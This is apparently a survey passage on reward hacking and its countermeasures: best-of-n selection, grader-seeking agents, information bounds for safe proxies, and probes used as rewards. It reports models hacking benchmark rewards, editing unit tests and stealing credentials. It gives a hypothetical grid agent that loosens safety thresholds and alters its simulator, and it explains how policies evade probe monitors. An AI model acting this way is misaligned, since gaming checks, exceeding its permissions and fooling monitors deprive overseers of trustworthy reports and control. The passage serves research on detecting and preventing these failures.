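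The experiments so far give mixed results. Two rounds of retraining defeated the Adv-RM attack, which favors the optimists, but fifteen rounds did not stop evolutionary search from producing inputs that fooled a digit classifier. People could easily see that the exploits were bad in both cases, so neither result applies to work that people cannot judge.

One proposal from this debate would avoid ever rewarding a policy for an exploit that people can recognize. Developers train a policy against the current reward model, have people label the results, and update the reward model. They then discard the policy and retrain from the previous checkpoint, moving on only when people approve of the results. This would take more labels than the usual procedure, and the number of extra labels would measure how much of a problem the reward model's lack of robustness is.

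### Agents that search for a high grade

Some researchers also argue against any design in which the trained agent itself searches for the plans that a grader rates highest. The grader could be a separate network or the agent's own prediction of a person's opinion.

One illustration is a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could raise a child who cares about working hard, or one who cares about doing whatever she would rate as hard work. At first the two behave alike. As the second child gets smarter, he notices that his mother, who has a crush on the gym teacher, unconsciously rates plans higher if they involve time near the teacher. Later he may find an argument persuasive enough to make her give any plan top marks. The child who values hard work could find the same argument, but he has no reason to look for it.

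On this view, an agent that wants a high rating will exploit the rating even if its task is as simple as making diamonds. The objection applies to agents that search the whole space of plans, including those that would fool the grader, but not to every use of a grader. Policy gradient training uses scores to change the policy's weights, and may produce a system that does good work without caring about scores. A person who thinks of three plans and picks the one that seems best is also using a grader, but only for best-of-3 selection among ordinary plans.

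Critics replied that the alternative has a similar problem. Training meant to make an agent value diamonds might accidentally reward a plan that produced pictures of diamonds. The agent could then pursue pictures as energetically as the other agent pursues ratings. A grader also only has to be good enough that this particular agent can't find its errors. And whether it is safe to consider just two or three plans depends on what generated them.

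Defenders of the objection answered that training can instill the wrong goal in either kind of agent, so the grader's errors are an additional problem for an agent that pursues ratings. The critics were not convinced that two problems must be worse than one, since that depends on how large each is. The objection is sound on the narrower question of search, because choosing among a few ordinary plans limits how often a grader's rare errors determine the choice, and searching all plans removes that limit. But this doesn't show that developers can instill the right values more reliably than they can build a good grader.

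### When the base model aims at the evaluator

The factor-n bound protects against bad outcomes only while they are rare in the base distribution. This protection weakens as n grows, and repeated rounds of selection and training can remove it.

Best-of-n's protection against rare exploits also disappears if the base model already tends to produce outputs that exploit the evaluator. Developers often apply best-of-n to a model that has been through reinforcement learning, so the base distribution is that of the trained model. If that training raised an exploit's frequency from one in a million to 5%, and the evaluator ranks the exploit first, best-of-64 returns it 96% of the time. The factor-n bound still holds, but 64 times 5% is more than 100%, so it no longer limits how often the exploit is returned.

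A base model that understands the evaluator could also produce errors that ordinary sampling would never reach. The best string that Kwa and colleagues found by gradient search would have taken about 10^582 draws from a model writing normal text. A model that knew which strings the reward model overrates, and wanted a high score, could write one on its first attempt. The search would then have happened inside the model, so the number of samples would not measure it.

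Gao and colleagues did not study this adversarial case, but they expected that later systems might become capable of it and warned that their scaling laws might then no longer hold. They also suggested the change could be abrupt, in which case experiments on weaker models would give little warning.

Models have since become much better at exploiting the tests that developers set them. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 2025 and 2026 in which frontier models routinely hacked benchmark rewards. It also cites reports from OpenAI and the research groups METR and Redwood Research of stolen credentials. Agents have also edited unit tests to improve their benchmark results. These cases show that models can find and use flaws in a grader, so developers can no longer assume that a base model's errors are accidental.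 They are weaker evidence about learned evaluators, because many coding benchmarks grade answers with ordinary programs.

A successful exploit is not necessarily dangerous. Researchers call a proxy hackable if it ranks one policy above another that is truly better. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that hackability leaves open whether the resulting policy is beneficial, harmful or catastrophic.

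Researchers can look for signs that a model aims at its evaluator before exploits become common. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a test that uses the same set of candidate solutions throughout training, sorted by their proxy and true rewards. At each checkpoint, researchers read the model's internal activity while it assesses these solutions. Since the solutions stay the same, a change in the readings must come from the model. Readings taken while the model writes its own solutions would be less informative, because they might only reflect which exploit it was writing.

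### How much information a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies the extreme case of an agent that knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest possible proxy score. The proxy is fixed and rewards outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe with two baselines. A robot controlled by a random, untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. They call the true value of this outcome the contemporary value. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random reward function might rearrange the whole world to suit it, and the true value of that outcome is the primordial value. A result is catastrophic if its true value falls below a threshold V† between these two values.

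Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent for an electricity grid that is rewarded for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered by sensors, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Either exploit would be easy to forbid once someone had thought of it, but they argue that there are too many possible exploits to list in advance.

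Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the information that a safe proxy must contain about the true reward:

information ≥ (1/p) · KL(V† ‖ ε).

Here p is the best chance a capable agent has, averaged over environments, of bringing about any one particular outcome. The KL term compares two biased coins that come up heads with probabilities V† and ε, where ε is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. The factor 1/p arises because the agent may be unlikely to reach any one safe outcome, so the proxy has to identify about 1/p safe outcomes to make it likely that the agent can reach one.

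With V† = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the KL term is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, a safe proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. A human choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 billion comparisons. The largest experiment of Aouad and colleagues used 300,000. Marklund and colleagues expect realistic cases to require far more information. They suggest that describing a single outcome of the coding agent's work might take terabytes, and that the agent might need millions or billions of these descriptions.

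The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, but reward models are useful because they generalize. A second theorem sorts outcomes into known groups, with all outcomes in a group having the same value. The bound has the same form, but p is now the chance of reaching the most attainable group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this p would still be tiny if similar outcomes are attainable in the same environments. But a single group that an agent could reach almost anywhere, such as outcomes that leave everything roughly as it is, would bring p close to 1 and reduce the bound in the example to about 2.3 bits. The result therefore depends heavily on how outcomes are grouped in the real world, which nobody has measured.

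*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) reaches a milder conclusion with a different argument. It proves that a catastrophic proxy can exist at any level of misspecification, however small, by constructing one that disagrees with human values only in a tiny region around the worst outcome. The paper describes such a proxy as unnatural and suggests that the most natural proxies would probably be well aligned if they had to meet strong conditions. However, ordinary training has produced image classifiers that give near-perfect scores to noise-like images, so a natural training process can still leave large errors for a strong optimizer to find.

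Marklund and colleagues also prove that weaker optimization can help. They start from the best policies an agent could choose without information, and maximize λ times the expected proxy score minus the KL divergence from those policies. This is exponential tilting again, with λ in place of 1/β. For any limit on the proxy's information, however small, there is a proxy within that limit and a λ that together give a higher true value than the contemporary value, provided that some of the starting policies are better than others. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find λ.

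The theorems concern how strongly an agent optimizes. The bad result can occur without a gradient, and using a gradient does not guarantee it. Best-of-n has an advantage here because its strength is easy to limit. But the starting policies are safe only because they are incompetent, like the robot that falls over, so a capable language model offers less assurance. Marklund and colleagues leave two very important practical questions to later work: when a trained system with frozen weights is safe, and whether continual updates to the objective can prevent catastrophe.

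### Probes as rewards and selectors

A probe is a small network that reads a larger model's internal activity and estimates whether some concept is present, such as a false claim. It is a learned evaluator that takes this activity as input instead of the text. Developers can use its score as a training reward or to choose among samples.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used both gradient-based optimization and best-of-n selection to reduce false claims by Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. Their probes first flagged claims that were probably false. The model then had to maintain, retract or correct each one, and further probes scored the retractions and corrections. These probes were trained on verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with access to web search. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with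 an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini directly.

With best-of-32 selection, the full system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of that reduction, 10 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place and 13 from its corrections and retractions. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections as the model wrote, which made it more careful in the rest of the answer. Most of the improvement therefore does not directly measure optimization against the probes.

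The selection results are more direct. Prasad and colleagues drew up to 256 corrections or retractions per claim from the untrained model, chose between correction and retraction by majority vote, and kept the sample of that type with the highest probe score. The success rate, as judged by Gemini, kept rising up to n = 256, where it was nearly 15 percentage points higher than when Gemma graded the samples in words. The probe scores therefore remained useful under fairly strong selection. But the final judge used the same prompts and tools as the judge that labeled the probes' training data, so the test could miss errors that both made.

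During training, the reward probes read the activity of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text. The trained model could therefore raise its reward by changing what it wrote, but not by changing how it represented the same words. After 360 steps, the probes selected equally successful corrections whether they read the frozen copy or the trained model. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before training (63.4 versus 63.6), so it had not simply learned to say less. Prasad and colleagues caution that a model might still learn to fool the probes with longer optimization.

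Fel and colleagues, who like Prasad and colleagues work at the interpretability company Goodfire, compared training with and without the probe's gradient. If the probe reads the model that is being trained, its score q depends on the weights θ in two ways, and the derivative of the average score has two terms:

∇_θ E[q] = E[q ∇_θ log π] + E[∇_θ q].

The gradient of a probe's expected score has two terms. The first is the score-only policy gradient, which changes how likely each answer is. The second follows the probe's slope back into the model and changes the score the same answer gets. Suppose a probe gives a reading of 3 to an answer that cheats. Training to lower the reading through the first term makes that answer rarer. Training through the second term can shift the model's internal activity until the reading is 0, while the model still gives the answer just as often.

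Fel and colleagues found that both versions could suppress reward hacking. Letting the gradient through substantially damaged the original probe's ability to detect hacking, while without the gradient the probe stayed largely reliable. Where the original probe failed, a new linear probe fitted to the trained model could usually still recover the information. Because the same probe supplied the score in both cases, this is unusually close to a controlled test of what an evaluator's gradient adds. The experiments measured whether the probe remained accurate, but not whether answers with equal scores had equal true value.

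In a separate experiment on harmful answers, the reward came from a fixed direction in a frozen copy of the initial model, calculated as the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless examples. At the same level of usefulness, this reward led to fewer harmful answers than probes that the researchers kept updating during training. Updating an evaluator on the policy's new outputs helped reward models in the earlier experiments, but it evidently does not always help.

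Freezing the model that a probe reads does not remove the probe's ordinary errors. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) trains a model to write practice tasks, using a probe on a frozen model to estimate how useful each task would be. A separate check first rejects invalid tasks. The paper also tries an ensemble of probes with a worst-case rule, because a policy can still learn to write tasks with features that a single probe overrates.

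Length was one such feature in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). Early probes that averaged the model's internal activity over a whole answer, or read only its last token, were very sensitive to the answer's length, so the policy easily escaped detection as answers grew longer during training. A probe that learned how heavily to weigh each part of an answer was less affected by length and could still detect a short passage of cheating in a long answer. The simple probes failed in much the same way as reward models that overrate long answers, although the probes read the model's internal activity instead of its words.
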